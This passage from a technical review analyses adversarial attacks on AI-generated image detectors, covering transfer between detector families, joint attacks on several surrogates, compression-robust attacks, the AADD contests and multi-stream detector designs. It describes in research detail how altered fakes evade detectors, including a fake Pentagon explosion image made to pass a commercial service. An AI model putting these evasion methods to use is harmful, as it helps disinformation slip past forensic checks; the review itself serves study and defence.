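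Every attack on a single detector barely affected at least one of the others (ASR of 7.5% or less). This supports fusion against an attacker who has one surrogate, provided the analyst chooses the detectors well. If a system combined CNNSpot with UnivFD, at least one of the two would lose less than 10% of its AUROC, whichever of the seven detectors the attacker used as the surrogate. Combining CNNSpot with Corvi would help much less, because an attack on either nearly reverses how both rank real and generated images.

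Attacks often transferred better in one direction than the other. Attacks on Corvi lowered the AUROC of DRCT-ConvNeXt by 90.8%, but attacks on DRCT-ConvNeXt lowered Corvi's by only 7.7%. Mavali and colleagues, whose team shares two members with RAID's, found the same asymmetry with a budget of 8/255 and different training images. Their attacks on Corvi lowered the AUROC of DRCT-ConvNeXt from 0.856 to 0.007, while attacks on DRCT-ConvNeXt lowered Corvi's only from 0.854 to 0.764. Awad and colleagues also report asymmetric transfer between other detectors. So when attacks on one detector fail against another, an analyst can't infer that attacks on the second would fail against the first.

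Attacks built against CNNSpot and Corvi hurt the Koutlis detector more than any other CLIP-based detector, with losses of 35.2% and 41.4%. This may be because it uses CLIP's intermediate layers, which keep more of the fine detail that those two networks use. If so, a detector that draws on two kinds of evidence can also have the weaknesses of both.

### Why the families separate

In *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on frequencies. They attacked four CLIP-based detectors and four convolutional networks, the type that includes CNNSpot and Corvi, and measured the spectra of the resulting noise. The noise that fooled the convolutional networks was strongest at medium to high frequencies, while the noise that fooled the CLIP-based detectors was strongest at medium to low frequencies.

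To check whether the detectors relied on different frequencies, the researchers progressively blurred the images, removing the finest detail first. The CLIP-based detector reached its best performance with only the lowest frequencies, up to 0.2 on their scale. The convolutional network needed frequencies up to 0.3 to do about as well. Pairing the two therefore resembles D4's division of the spectrum, except that the detectors' frequency ranges overlap and nobody has balanced them.

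Shared pretraining probably matters too, since all three CLIP-based detectors in RAID start from versions of the same kind of network. Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of otherwise similar detectors and found that shared pretraining raised transfer by 9 percentage points under one attack and 21 under another. Training the detectors for their new task apparently didn't remove weaknesses from pretraining.

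The division into families is only a rough guide to whether attacks transfer. In De Rosa and colleagues' tests, attacks transferred well among three convolutional networks that don't shrink the image early, even though one had a different basic design. Attacks on these three did not transfer well to a network like CNNSpot, which does shrink the image early. In RAID, however, attacks on Corvi transferred to CNNSpot almost perfectly. Each study trained these networks on shared data, so different training data within either study doesn't explain the disagreement.

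De Rosa and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with RAID's low figures for CNNSpot and Corvi. Attacks carried from one family to the other succeeded less than 46% of the time at the lower strength and less than 64% at the higher one. But these rates, like FPBA's, average over real and fake images, so 46% could mean that 92% of the fakes pass as real.

Separating the two directions showed that attacks on CLIP-based detectors helped fakes get past convolutional networks. Attacks on convolutional networks mainly made real images look fake to CLIP-based detectors, and only at strengths that noticeably damaged the picture. A forger with a CLIP-based surrogate may therefore do better against a pair that combines both kinds of detector than RAID's AUROC figures suggest.

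In Mavali and colleagues' results, attacks computed on UnivFD lowered Corvi's AUROC from 0.854 to 0.633. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how much detection drops at a practical one. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the share of fakes that Corvi caught fell from 60% to 30%.

### Attacks computed on six detectors at once

The case for fusion looks much weaker when the attacker has several surrogates. Eddoubi and colleagues left out one detector at a time and computed each attack on the average loss of the other six:

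$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{m=1}^{6} L\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The AUROC of the seventh detector, which played no part in the calculation, fell by between 54.7% and 97.6%. All seven ended below chance, with AUROCs between 0.02 and 0.36. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered the average AUROC by only 9.8% to 15.9% across all three budgets, so the damage comes from the calculation rather than from noise in general.

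However, most of the detectors left out had close relatives among the six. When UnivFD was the target, the six still included two other CLIP-based detectors. For six of the seven targets, the joint attack did worse than the best attack on a single detector. Against CNNSpot, for example, it reached 73.5%, compared with 99.3% for an attack on Corvi alone. But the joint attack doesn't require the attacker to know which family the target belongs to.

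Cavia, the only detector limited to small patches, resisted the joint attack best. This fits the idea that an unusual design helps, but its AUROC still fell from about 0.80 to 0.36. Mamede and colleagues, who studied 60 detectors, also found that attacks succeed more often when the surrogates include close relatives of the target. The attacker's best-case success rate rose from 64% without close relatives to 96% when all the other detectors could be used as surrogates.

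To evade a fused system, a single altered image would have to fool all its detectors. RAID doesn't measure how often this happens. The researchers computed a separate set of altered images for each target detector, and they don't report how many fakes got past several detectors together. For the dataset they released, they altered all the images to fool the seven detectors jointly, but they tested those images only on other detectors.

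The joint attack was also fairly simple. It followed the average loss, so some detectors can dominate the search, as with D4. Here, the detectors that the attack has already fooled dominate, because this loss gives them the largest gradients. Attacking the highest score instead would avoid this.

Eddoubi and colleagues also tried the Common Weakness Attack, which looks for changes that work on all the surrogates. With a budget of 8/255, it lowered the held-out detector's AUROC by 85.7% on average, slightly more than PGD did with twice the budget (81.7%). The gain over PGD was largest against CNNSpot, where the ASR at 8/255 rose from 53.8% to 93.7%.

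RAID's altered images look closer to the originals at the smaller budget. Their structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical pictures, averages 0.85 at 8/255 but only 0.63 at 16/255. Eddoubi and colleagues don't call the changes imperceptible, and they treat the larger budgets as a worst case. The attack in the main transfer table is therefore more conspicuous than those that defeated single detectors by changing pixels by one level.

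### Detectors outside the group of seven

For a harder test, Eddoubi and colleagues computed one set of attacks on all seven detectors, then ran nine other detectors on the altered images. Four of the nine were simple classifiers they had trained on the features of pretrained networks, and the other five came from separate research teams. One of those five, AIDE, already combines several kinds of evidence in a single model. The table shows the results at 16/255.

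| Detector | AUROC before attack | AUROC after attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 14.7% |
| DINOv2-Reg | 0.85 | 0.75 | 12.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.82 | 0.70 | 14.2% |
| CoDE | 0.89 | 0.65 | 27.7% |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1% |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9% |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9% |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1% |

Seven of the nine detectors lost less than 28%, far less than any detector lost when the researchers left it out of the original group. The first three lost no more than random noise had caused the original seven to lose, so the attack may have had little to do with it. An attack on many detectors evidently doesn't work on every other detector, and the strong results in the main table are probably due in large part to surrogates that were related to the target detector.

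These results support fusion only modestly. The seven more resistant detectors had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.75 after the attack, too low to catch many fakes without many false alarms. DDA, the most accurate of the nine before the attack, fell well below chance even though its developers had trained it independently. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) likewise reports that attacks on reconstruction-based detectors transfer to detectors whose training data or method the attacker doesn't know.

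Eddoubi and colleagues also ran a small test on two commercial services, using 50 real images and 50 fakes, each in an unaltered and an altered version. Sightengine detected 66% of the unaltered fakes and none of the altered ones. HIVE's detection rate fell from 60% to 44%, a difference of eight images. Both services classified all the real images correctly. With so few images, HIVE's drop may be due to chance, but Sightengine's is unlikely to be.

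In one case, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that had spread on social media in 2023 and affected the stock market. Sightengine rated the original as fake with 70% confidence. After they added noise computed on a single surrogate, the Corvi detector, Sightengine rated the picture as real with 91% confidence.

A transferred attack can also make a detector flag real photographs as fake, which is not what a forger wants. In Mavali and colleagues' larger test of HIVE, the noise mainly caused such false alarms on one of the two image sets. HIVE still recognised 82% of the altered fakes there but only 69% of the altered real photographs. Mavali and colleagues suggest that in high-resolution images the noise itself resembles a trace of machine generation.

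### Compression and resizing

Eddoubi and colleagues saved RAID's images in a lossless format, whereas a social media platform would usually compress them. In an appendix experiment, they processed the images from the joint attack before running the detector left out of that attack. The table gives the ASR at 16/255, measured against the AUROC on clean, unprocessed images, so it includes any drop in AUROC caused by the processing itself. For the last column, they shrank each image from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64 and enlarged it again.

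| Detector left out | No processing | JPEG, quality 75 | Shrunk and enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 73.5% | 72.8% | 27.4% |
| Corvi | 87.0% | 83.2% | 60.9% |
| DRCT-ConvNeXt | 78.2% | 73.9% | 34.2% |
| Cavia | 54.7% | 55.6% | 3.2% |
| UnivFD | 86.5% | 45.2% | 13.0% |
| Koutlis | 94.3% | 67.2% | 52.5% |
| DRCT-CLIP | 97.6% | 55.3% | 4.4% |

JPEG compression hardly helped the detectors that work directly on pixels. It weakened the attack on the CLIP-based detectors, but not enough to make them useful, since UnivFD only recovered to about chance. Shrinking the image restored most of UnivFD's performance, to an AUROC of roughly 0.79. An analyst could therefore also run a CLIP-based detector on a shrunken copy of the image, giving a fused system another input with little extra work.

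But these attacks were not designed to survive processing, and an attacker can design one that is. Mavali and colleagues used a joint attack that randomly resizes the image at each step of the search, with a budget of 8/255, and left each of the four detectors out of the attack in turn. After the altered images were shrunk to three quarters of their size and compressed at JPEG quality 50, the left-out detectors had an average AUROC of 0.015. After the heavier laundering described earlier, the average was 0.282, compared with 0.666 for the same laundering without an attack.

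## The AADD challenges: contestants against a set of deepfake detectors

RAID's researchers chose the attacks themselves. In IPLab's *1st Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2025), or AADD-2025, many teams competed to find the best attack on the same four detectors. Researchers from the University of Catania, the University of Cagliari and SUNY Polytechnic Institute organised the contest for ACM Multimedia, a research conference. Each team altered the same machine-made images, mostly portraits, so that the detectors would accept them as real. The altered images also had to stay close to the originals.

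### The images and the four detectors

According to *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025* (Göller, Graner and colleagues, 2025), the set held 1,403 images from GANs and diffusion models. Of these, 693 were high-quality, at 512 by 512 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and 710 were low-quality, at 256 by 256. IPLab made the low-quality images by resizing pictures and compressing them by varying amounts, to imitate social media. The teams could download two of the four detectors. IPLab kept the other two hidden and ran them only in the final evaluation.

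| Detector | Input | Type of network | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Pixels | Convolutional | Open |
| DenseNet-121 | Pixels | Convolutional | Open |
| ViT-B/16 | Pixels | Transformer | Hidden |
| DenseNet-121-DCT | DCT amplitudes | Convolutional | Hidden |

A vision transformer (ViT) splits an image into patches and compares all of them with each other, while a convolutional network builds up its result from small neighbourhoods. The four detectors cover two feature domains and two kinds of network. The hidden transformer takes the same input as the open detectors but has a different design, while the hidden DCT detector uses the design of one of the open detectors with a different input.

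### How the score worked

For every detector that an altered image fooled, the team earned that image's structural similarity (SSIM) to the original:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{f=1}^{4}\;\sum_{k=1}^{1403} \text{SSIM}(x_k, x'_k)\cdot\bigl[f \text{ accepts } x'_k \text{ as real}\bigr]$$

Here $x'_k$ is the altered version of image $x_k$, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. An image with a similarity of 0.9 that fools two detectors earns 1.8 points. The highest possible score is 5,612, and a team that fooled only the two open detectors could score at most 2,806.

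The challenge did not require any image to fool all four detectors. If the similarities were equal, a team that fooled only the two open detectors with every image would score the same as a team that fooled all four with half of its images and none with the rest. Against a system that fused the four detectors with the at-least-one rule, the first team would get no fakes through and the second would get half of its fakes through.

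Seventeen teams registered, and IPLab ranked thirteen:

| Rank | Team | Institution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MR-CAS | University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2,740 |
| 2 | Safe AI | Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology | 2,709 |
| 3 | RoMa | Fraunhofer SIT | 2,679 |
| 4 | GRADIANT | Gradiant | 2,631 |
| 5 | DASH | Sungkyunkwan University | 2,618 |
| 6 | SecureML | University of Cagliari | 2,490 |
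| 7 | MICV | Ant Group | 2,434 |
| 8 | WHU_PB | Wuhan University | 2,354 |
| 9 | The Adversaries | Singapore Institute of Technology | 2,341 |
| 10 | DeFakePol | Samsung Research Poland | 1,665 |
| 11 | False Negative | Hong Kong Polytechnic University | 1,602 |
| 12 | VYAKRITI 2.0 | Chandigarh University | 1,041 |
| 13 | MILab | University of Science and Technology of China | 110 |

Even the winning score is below 2,806, so the ranking alone doesn't show that any team fooled a hidden detector.

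### Results for each detector

The Fraunhofer team, RoMa, first compared three types of attack on the open detectors. Ordinary processing, such as blurring and compression, rarely fooled them, and the few operations that did made the image much less similar to the original. In one example, ResNet-50's estimated probability that the image was fake fell to 0.45%, but the SSIM was only 0.19. Noise confined to one region could fool a detector, but only if the region was fairly large. Faint noise across the whole picture worked best, although Göller and colleagues give only examples for the other two types, not success rates.

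For their entry, they then added noise across the whole image, using weak noise on the low-quality images and stronger noise, designed to transfer better, on the high-quality ones. The table shows the share of altered fakes that each detector classified as real.

| Detector | Low-quality images (mean SSIM 0.997) | High-quality images (mean SSIM 0.869) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (open) | 99.2% | 98.0% |
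| DenseNet-121 (open) | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (hidden) | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| DenseNet-121-DCT (hidden) | 3.0% | 4.8% |

The stronger noise fooled the hidden detectors somewhat more often but scored lower, at about 1.79 points per image compared with 2.00 for the weak noise, because it lost more points for reduced similarity than it gained from fooling those detectors. A team that cared only about its score therefore had little reason to pursue small gains against the hidden detectors.

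RoMa had also trained two surrogates, one of them a ViT-B/16 like the hidden transformer, but the matching design hardly helped. Göller and colleagues think differences in training were part of the reason, since the hidden detectors were also trained on a second collection of real faces that RoMa had not used.

In *MIG-COW*, the second-placed team (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested their method on all four detectors, alongside the basic attack PGD and two existing attacks designed to transfer better. Each attack could change pixel values by up to 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255. Except in the last row, the team computed each attack using only the two open detectors.

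| Attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 (hidden) | DenseNet-121-DCT (hidden) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.5% | 60.4% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 1,655 |
| MI-FGSM | 88.0% | 93.9% | 3.4% | 9.1% | 2,485 |
| MIG | 96.9% | 90.0% | 3.6% | 9.9% | 2,577 |
| MIG-COW | 100% | 99.9% | 3.5% | 10.8% | 2,747 |
| MIG-COW with an added transformer | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.5% | 9.7% | 2,709 |

Switching from PGD to MIG-COW raised success by about 40 percentage points against the open detectors but only 3 points against each hidden one. The last row matches the team's official score. The added surrogate was a public transformer that had not been trained on the contest's images and recognised only about 70% of the unaltered fakes. Without it, the team would have won with a score of 2,747.

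These success rates may slightly overstate the transfer. The organisers checked that both open detectors recognised every original image, but neither team reports how many originals the hidden detectors missed, and any such misses would count as successes. Misses were probably rare, since the transformer accepted only 0.5% of the images as real after PGD, and the DCT detector accepted only 3.9% of RoMa's images overall.

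### The winning attack and the organisers' conclusions

The winners, MR-CAS, used a latent-space attack. Like StealthDiffusion, it alters an image generator's compressed description of the picture. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) computed the attack on ResNet-50 and tested it on DenseNet-121. The attack succeeded every time, with an SSIM of 0.78. A conventional pixel attack with a budget of 8/255 had almost the same SSIM but succeeded only 15% of the time. Doubling the budget raised its success rate to 43% and lowered the SSIM to 0.60.

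Pei and colleagues give no results for the hidden detectors, but a rough success rate can be estimated from the winning score. The organisers, Battiato, Casu and colleagues (2025), report in *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* that the top three entries had similarities between 0.74 and 0.93. The second and third teams had 0.92 and 0.93, so the winners must have had 0.74. At that similarity, the winning score of 2,740 points means that each image fooled 2.64 detectors on average. At most two of these were open, so the attack fooled the hidden detectors in about 32% of cases, compared with 5.6% for Safe AI and 3.5% for RoMa.

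If this estimate is right, the first two teams reached nearly the same score in very different ways. MR-CAS damaged the images more and got far more of them past the hidden detectors. But the 32% is an average over two detectors. MR-CAS may have fooled each of them about a third of the time, or it may have fooled the transformer 64% of the time and never fooled the DCT detector. The score doesn't show whether the attack transferred from pixel-based detectors to frequency-based ones.

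Battiato and colleagues' main conclusions were that latent-space attacks outperform pixel-level ones, that attacking several models at once improves transfer, and that attacks aimed at both convolutional networks and transformers are the most effective. The estimate for MR-CAS supports the first conclusion for transfer, though the winning margin was only 31 points. Pixel attacks can also transfer between the two open detectors. In *MS-GAGA*, Ho, Lee and colleagues (2025) fooled each of them at least 98.8% of the time without using that detector's gradients. However, their mean SSIM was only 0.69, and their method picks the better of two altered images after checking which ones fool the detectors.

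The evidence for the third conclusion is weak. Safe AI and RoMa included transformers among their surrogates, but the hidden transformer still detected at least 96.8% of their fakes. Adding a transformer made Safe AI's attack less effective. A poorly trained surrogate does not test the idea fairly, but these two entries give no reason to think that mixing network types is enough. Battiato and colleagues themselves list transferring attacks between different kinds of model as an unsolved problem.

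*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later study using the same test images, had more success against transformers. It let an AI agent choose and mix attacks from several domains, including the frequency domain. These attacks fooled two unseen transformers 41% to 44% of the time on low-quality images and 29% to 32% on high-quality ones, while the strongest attack without an agent fooled them 13% to 20% of the time. However, all the detectors took pixels as input and had learned from the same training images.

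### What the contest shows about fusion

Nobody in AADD-2025 attacked a fused system, but the results for single detectors limit how many fakes could have passed a fused system. Under the at-least-one rule, that number can't exceed the number that fooled the most resistant detector, which was 45 of 1,403 images for RoMa and 21 for Safe AI. A fused system would therefore have caught at least 96.8% and 98.5% of their fakes, respectively. A majority vote would have been less reliable, because most of the altered images fooled exactly two of the four detectors and would have produced a tie.

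The hidden transformer would have met the same minimum on its own, but with fusion the analyst doesn't have to know which detectors the attacker has obtained. If the attacker has ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the other two detectors still catch nearly everything these two teams produced. The winning entry would have done better, but if it fooled both open detectors every time, at most about a third of its images could have fooled all four.

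Using a different feature domain did not clearly make a detector harder to evade than using a different network design. In every test by Seo and colleagues, the DCT detector missed more of the altered fakes than the transformer did, although the transformer took pixels as input, like the open detectors. RoMa's results for the two detectors were similar. These results can't settle which difference matters more, because there was only one detector of each kind and their training is partly unknown. However, they do mean that the low transfer rates are not good evidence for combining feature domains in particular.

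The teams also had only two open detectors, and the score discouraged large changes. In RAID, joint attacks on six detectors with larger budgets brought every left-out detector below chance. No team had full access to all four detectors, so the contest provides little evidence about an adaptive attack on the whole set. It also doesn't measure how many extra false alarms fusion causes, because the test set contained no real photographs.

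### The 2026 contest

IPLab's *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2026) was closer to real use. Before running the detectors, the organisers put each team's images through randomly chosen compression and processing like that of social media platforms. The compression methods included JPEG AI, a newer standard based on neural networks. The test set grew to 1,600 fakes, and the score also included LPIPS, which compares two images using features extracted by a neural network.

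The organisers also changed the range of detectors, training several on frequency components. They released two detectors, one of them frequency-based, so teams could compute attacks on both pixels and frequencies with full access to the models. IPLab gives the total number of detectors as eight in one place and six in another.

| Rank | Team | Institution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FakeBusters@UNISA | University of Salerno | 5,561.78 |
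| 2 | CASALab MSU | University of Salerno | 4,725.74 |
| 3 | Mizhi Lab | University of Southampton and National University of Defense Technology, China | 2,845.52 |
| 4 | BalzanaBits | University of Siena | 2,725.45 |
| 5 | Fraunhofer SIT | Fraunhofer SIT | 2,694.42 |
| 6 | GhostChamber | IISER Bhopal | 2,543.99 |
| 7 | Harmony Forge | Beijing Union University | 2,356.23 |
| 8 | Safe AI | Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology | 2,286.86 |
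| 9 | PRLAB | Sangmyung University | 2,282.89 |
| 10 | AdverSiena | University of Siena | 1,652.26 |

These scores are not comparable with those from 2025, because the images, detectors and formula all changed. If each fooled detector again earned at most one point per image, the two released detectors could yield no more than 3,200 points. Both teams from Salerno scored well above that, so they must have fooled hidden detectors as well. The winners must have succeeded in at least a quarter of their attempts on hidden detectors, even after compression.

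The other eight scores could have come from the released detectors alone. The ranking gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether the Salerno teams fooled hidden detectors in both domains or how many of their images fooled every detector.

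## Detectors that combine domains inside one model

In RAID and in IPLab's contests, each detector gave its own verdict. Many recent detectors combine several kinds of evidence earlier, inside one network. For example, a network may process noise residuals and CLIP features in separate branches, called streams, then join their outputs and compute a single score. Training makes that score accurate, but neither stream has to recognise fakes on its own. Separately trained detectors each learn to do this before a fusion rule combines their verdicts.

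Suppose each stream outputs 1 for a fake image and −1 for a genuine one, and the network multiplies the first output by four, adds the second, and flags any image with a total above zero. A fake then scores 5. If an attacker pushes the first stream's output to −1, the score falls to −3 and the fake passes, even though the second stream still outputs 1. The at-least-one rule would have flagged the image because of the second stream's output.

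### How joint training can favour one stream

Training can produce such unequal weights by itself. With the usual loss for two-way classification, the corrections that an example sends back to both streams are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

where m is the score in favour of the right answer. At the start m is about 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once an easily learned trace has raised m to 5, the factor is 0.007, about 75 times smaller. The other stream then almost stops learning, even if it is still poor.

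*CO-SPY* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of combining semantic features with artefact features. The semantic features come from CLIP, and the artefact features come from the difference between an image and a copy passed through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. The table shows average accuracy on images from recent generators, with no attacker.

| Method | Accuracy |
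|---|---|
| Semantic features only | 83.6% |
| Artefact features only | 76.1% |
| Average of the two finished scores | 84.3% |
| Higher of the two finished scores | 81.5% |
| One classifier trained on the joined features | 81.2% |
| CO-SPY | 87.7% |

A classifier trained on the joined features did worse than one trained on the semantic features alone, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting on one kind of feature. CO-SPY counters this by scaling each list of features by a factor computed for each image and randomly dropping features during training. This helps on ordinary images, but a white-box attacker can influence the scaling factors as well as the features.

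Joint training can also make the two tasks interfere with each other. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained on two kinds of artefact, one from an encoder and decoder and the other from a network that enlarges images. The correlation between the training gradients for the two averaged only 0.015 and was negative at 14 steps, where an update that helped with one kind of artefact tended to hurt the other. These gradients are taken with respect to the network's parameters rather than the pixels, so they don't show whether one attack would work on both kinds of evidence.

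A common remedy is to train the parts separately. *OmniAID* (2025) combines several specialised networks with a router that sets how much each one counts. Training the specialists first and the router afterwards gave 95.9% accuracy on GenImage, a standard test set with images from eight generators, compared with 86.6% for training everything together. Yet OmniAID lost the most in RAID's test on outside detectors, so separate training doesn't necessarily make a detector hard to attack.

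Streams built on large pretrained networks may also be biased toward what a picture shows. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports that such networks keep this bias even after forensic training. They made more mistakes on images whose content dominated the features, and weakening the content component improved detection of unfamiliar fakes.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Align, Don't Blend*, went furthest in separating evidence in an image's content from evidence in its low-level traces. They trained a vision-language model on generated pictures with implausible content, heavily processed to remove low-level traces. They trained a second network on photographs paired with copies that had passed through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, so that only low-level traces differed. The combined detector calls an image fake if at least one of the two networks does. Across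 five collections of images from the internet, the average of its accuracy on real and fake images was 91.8%, compared with 82.3% for the best earlier detector. Mixing the two kinds of training data made each network worse at its own task.

Their robustness tests used ordinary processing, such as repeated compression, instead of attacks designed to evade detection. The rule adds little protection when only one network flags a fake, as in the test of D4 with CNNDet. Such fakes probably include those with entirely plausible content.

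### Two streams and randomised input

The detector in *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* has one stream for content, built on a pretrained image network, and one for noise residuals. A small adapter weights and mixes their features. During training, each image is manipulated in three different ways, and the detector trains on the version that causes the largest loss. The manipulations come from six families: JPEG recompression with a shifted block grid, slight warping, removing noise and adding artificial grain, smoothing seams, small brightness or colour changes, and re-encoding images as social media apps do.

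When checking an image, the detector makes three slightly different versions by randomly varying the crop, the brightness curve and the position of the JPEG grid. It then averages their scores.

The test used 118 genuine and 122 fake face images, each in its original form and in six manipulated versions. The AUROC was 1.00 on all seven sets. At the chosen threshold, the detector classified every original image correctly. On the manipulated sets where it did worst, it made two mistakes per set, an accuracy of 99.2%.

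Added grain was the hardest manipulation. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the detector made 14 mistakes on those images, for an accuracy of 94.2%. It missed no fakes in this set even at a threshold of 0.857, so all 14 mistakes were apparently false alarms, affecting about 12% of the genuine photographs.

These figures don't measure resistance to an adaptive attack. The attacker had no gradients for the joined streams or the random step, and didn't query the detector to choose among manipulations. Training, threshold selection and testing all used the same six families. The paper describes earlier work in which applying several manipulations in sequence hid more than applying just one, but its own test applies them one at a time. The detector's designers acknowledge that they offer no guarantees against adaptive attackers.

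An attacker can account for the random versions by lowering the average score over many of them:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[s\bigl(r(x+\delta)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where r is a random version and s the detector's fake score. Unlike the secret feature subsets of 2018, this defence has no fixed key to protect, and the attacker only needs to know the range of variation. As a precedent for its random step, the paper cites a defence by Guo and colleagues that randomly crops, compresses and otherwise transforms images. Athalye and colleagues reduced that defence's accuracy to 0% by averaging over the randomness and approximating the steps that block gradients.

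It is also unclear how much the second stream contributes, because none of the ablations (tests with parts of the system removed or changed) removes a stream. They cover the training method, the random step and the maps that mark suspicious regions.

### AIDE: selected patches and semantic features

RAID's outside detectors also included AIDE, which Yan, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection*. AIDE divides an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, applies the DCT to each and ranks them by a score that gives high frequencies more weight. It keeps the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked patches, enlarges them and applies noise filters from the rich model. Two ResNet-50 networks turn the results into features. CLIP extracts features from the whole image, and a small classifier receives the combined features.

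AIDE, trained only on ProGAN images and ordinary photographs, averaged 92.8% accuracy on a benchmark with 16 generators. The table shows the results when Yan and colleagues left out parts of AIDE.

| Parts included | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| High-frequency patches | 76.1% |
| Low-frequency patches | 75.2% |
| CLIP features | 75.3% |
| Both kinds of patch | 76.7% |
| High-frequency patches and CLIP | 80.7% |
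| Low-frequency patches and CLIP | 84.2% |
| All three | 92.8% |

AIDE's parts clearly complement each other, but they are not redundant. A redundant detector would still work well after an attacker disabled one part, whereas AIDE loses 9 to 16 percentage points when CLIP or either kind of patch is removed. An attack could do more damage than removal, since it can make a stream's output misleading.

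JPEG compression at quality 95, which barely changes a picture, reduced AIDE's accuracy from 92.8% to 75.5%, close to the 75.3% that its CLIP features reached alone on uncompressed images. UnivFD, which uses only CLIP features, fell from 78.4% to 74.1%, so AIDE's lead shrank from 14 points to about one. Compression had probably made most of the evidence from the patches unusable, and the semantic stream could not make up for it.

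AIDE was less accurate on newer images. Its average accuracy was 86.9% on GenImage and at most 65.8% on Chameleon, a set of fakes that human judges had taken for photographs. In its best Chameleon result, it recognised 95% of the real images but only 27% of the fakes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues later measured an average accuracy of 54.5% for the published version on their five collections.

Yan and colleagues tested AIDE's robustness only with JPEG compression and blurring, which don't use the detector's gradients. RAID's transferred attack lowered AIDE's AUROC, also without using its gradients. A white-box test would also have to handle patch selection. Gradients pass through the noise filters and networks but not through the ranking that selects the patches, because a small change to the image usually leaves the same four patches selected and occasionally replaces one altogether.

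### Adding statistical moments to existing detectors

Instead of designing a new detector, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, added frequency statistics to six existing ones. They used the first four moments of DCT coefficients: the mean, the variance, the skewness, which measures asymmetry, and the kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values. For n values $z_i$ with mean $\bar z$,

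$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^4}{\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2\Bigr)^2}.$$

Sets of coefficients with almost the same variance can have very different kurtosis. If half of 100 coefficients are 1 and half are −1, the variance and kurtosis are both 1. If 98 are 0 and the other two are 7 and −7, the variance is 0.98 but the kurtosis is 50. A generator's grid pattern produces isolated peaks like those two values. Shahjahan and colleagues reasoned that attacks usually don't change the kurtosis, because the detectors they target rely mainly on image content, averages and variances.

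The attack images came from an earlier study by Abdullah and colleagues, who adjusted an image generator until its fakes fooled a substitute detector. The attack therefore changed the content of the picture, such as a facial expression, without adding noise. Because the images were made before the new features existed, the attacker had no gradients of the modified detectors and no reason to imitate the kurtosis of real photographs.

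The most prominent result comes from modifying D³, a detector that compares CLIP features of an image with those of a copy with shuffled patches. In its original evaluation, D³'s published accuracy was 97.9% on images from familiar generators and 86.7% on images from unfamiliar ones. Shahjahan and colleagues added a stream of noise residuals, random rotation of the shuffled patches and the four moments. Accuracy on one of the attack sets rose from 81.9% to 97.15%. Their main results don't include the modified version's accuracy on unattacked images.

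Part of that gain may have little to do with resisting attacks. The images in this set came from StyleCLIP, which edits generated faces to match a text description. The original D³ was only 80.8% accurate on ordinary StyleCLIP images, so the attack did not noticeably lower its accuracy. Shahjahan and colleagues included ordinary StyleCLIP images in the training data for their version but tested the original with its published parameters.

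The role of kurtosis in this version is doubtful too. According to the paper, the new module takes the values of one feature from the three streams, applies a DCT to those three numbers and computes their moments. But the kurtosis of three numbers is always 1.5, unless all three are equal, because their deviations from the mean, a, b and c, add up to zero and therefore satisfy $a^4+b^4+c^4=\tfrac12(a^2+b^2+c^2)^2$. If the module works as described, its kurtosis values are constant and can't help separate real images from fakes.

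Accuracy nevertheless jumped from 79.6% with three moments to 97.15% with four when Shahjahan and colleagues added the fourth moment. It had been 85.3% with the mean alone and 79.0% with two moments. However, 97.15% is also the accuracy of the full system, which includes the noise stream, and they did no ablations after adding that stream. The four-moment test may therefore have included the noise stream too, which could have caused much of the jump.

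The results for the other five detectors are better evidence for the moments, because most of these versions compute the moments from many coefficients of the image. Against attacks made with the most effective substitute, the loss in recall (the share of fakes caught) shrank from 88.4% to 9.8% for a DCT-based detector and from 70.9% to 15.0% for CNNSpot. It shrank only from 72.8% to 58.6% for Patch-Forensics, which examines small regions.

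In a preliminary experiment that came closer to an adaptive attack, Shahjahan and colleagues matched the kurtosis of fakes to that of real images in several frequency bands, and the improved DCT-based detector lost about 30% of its recall. This attack targeted a known feature without following the gradient of the detector's final score, so a full white-box attack could do more damage. On RAID's images, also a fixed set, the modified D³ had an average precision of 0.873, compared with 0.857 for the original.

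### An audio detector that votes

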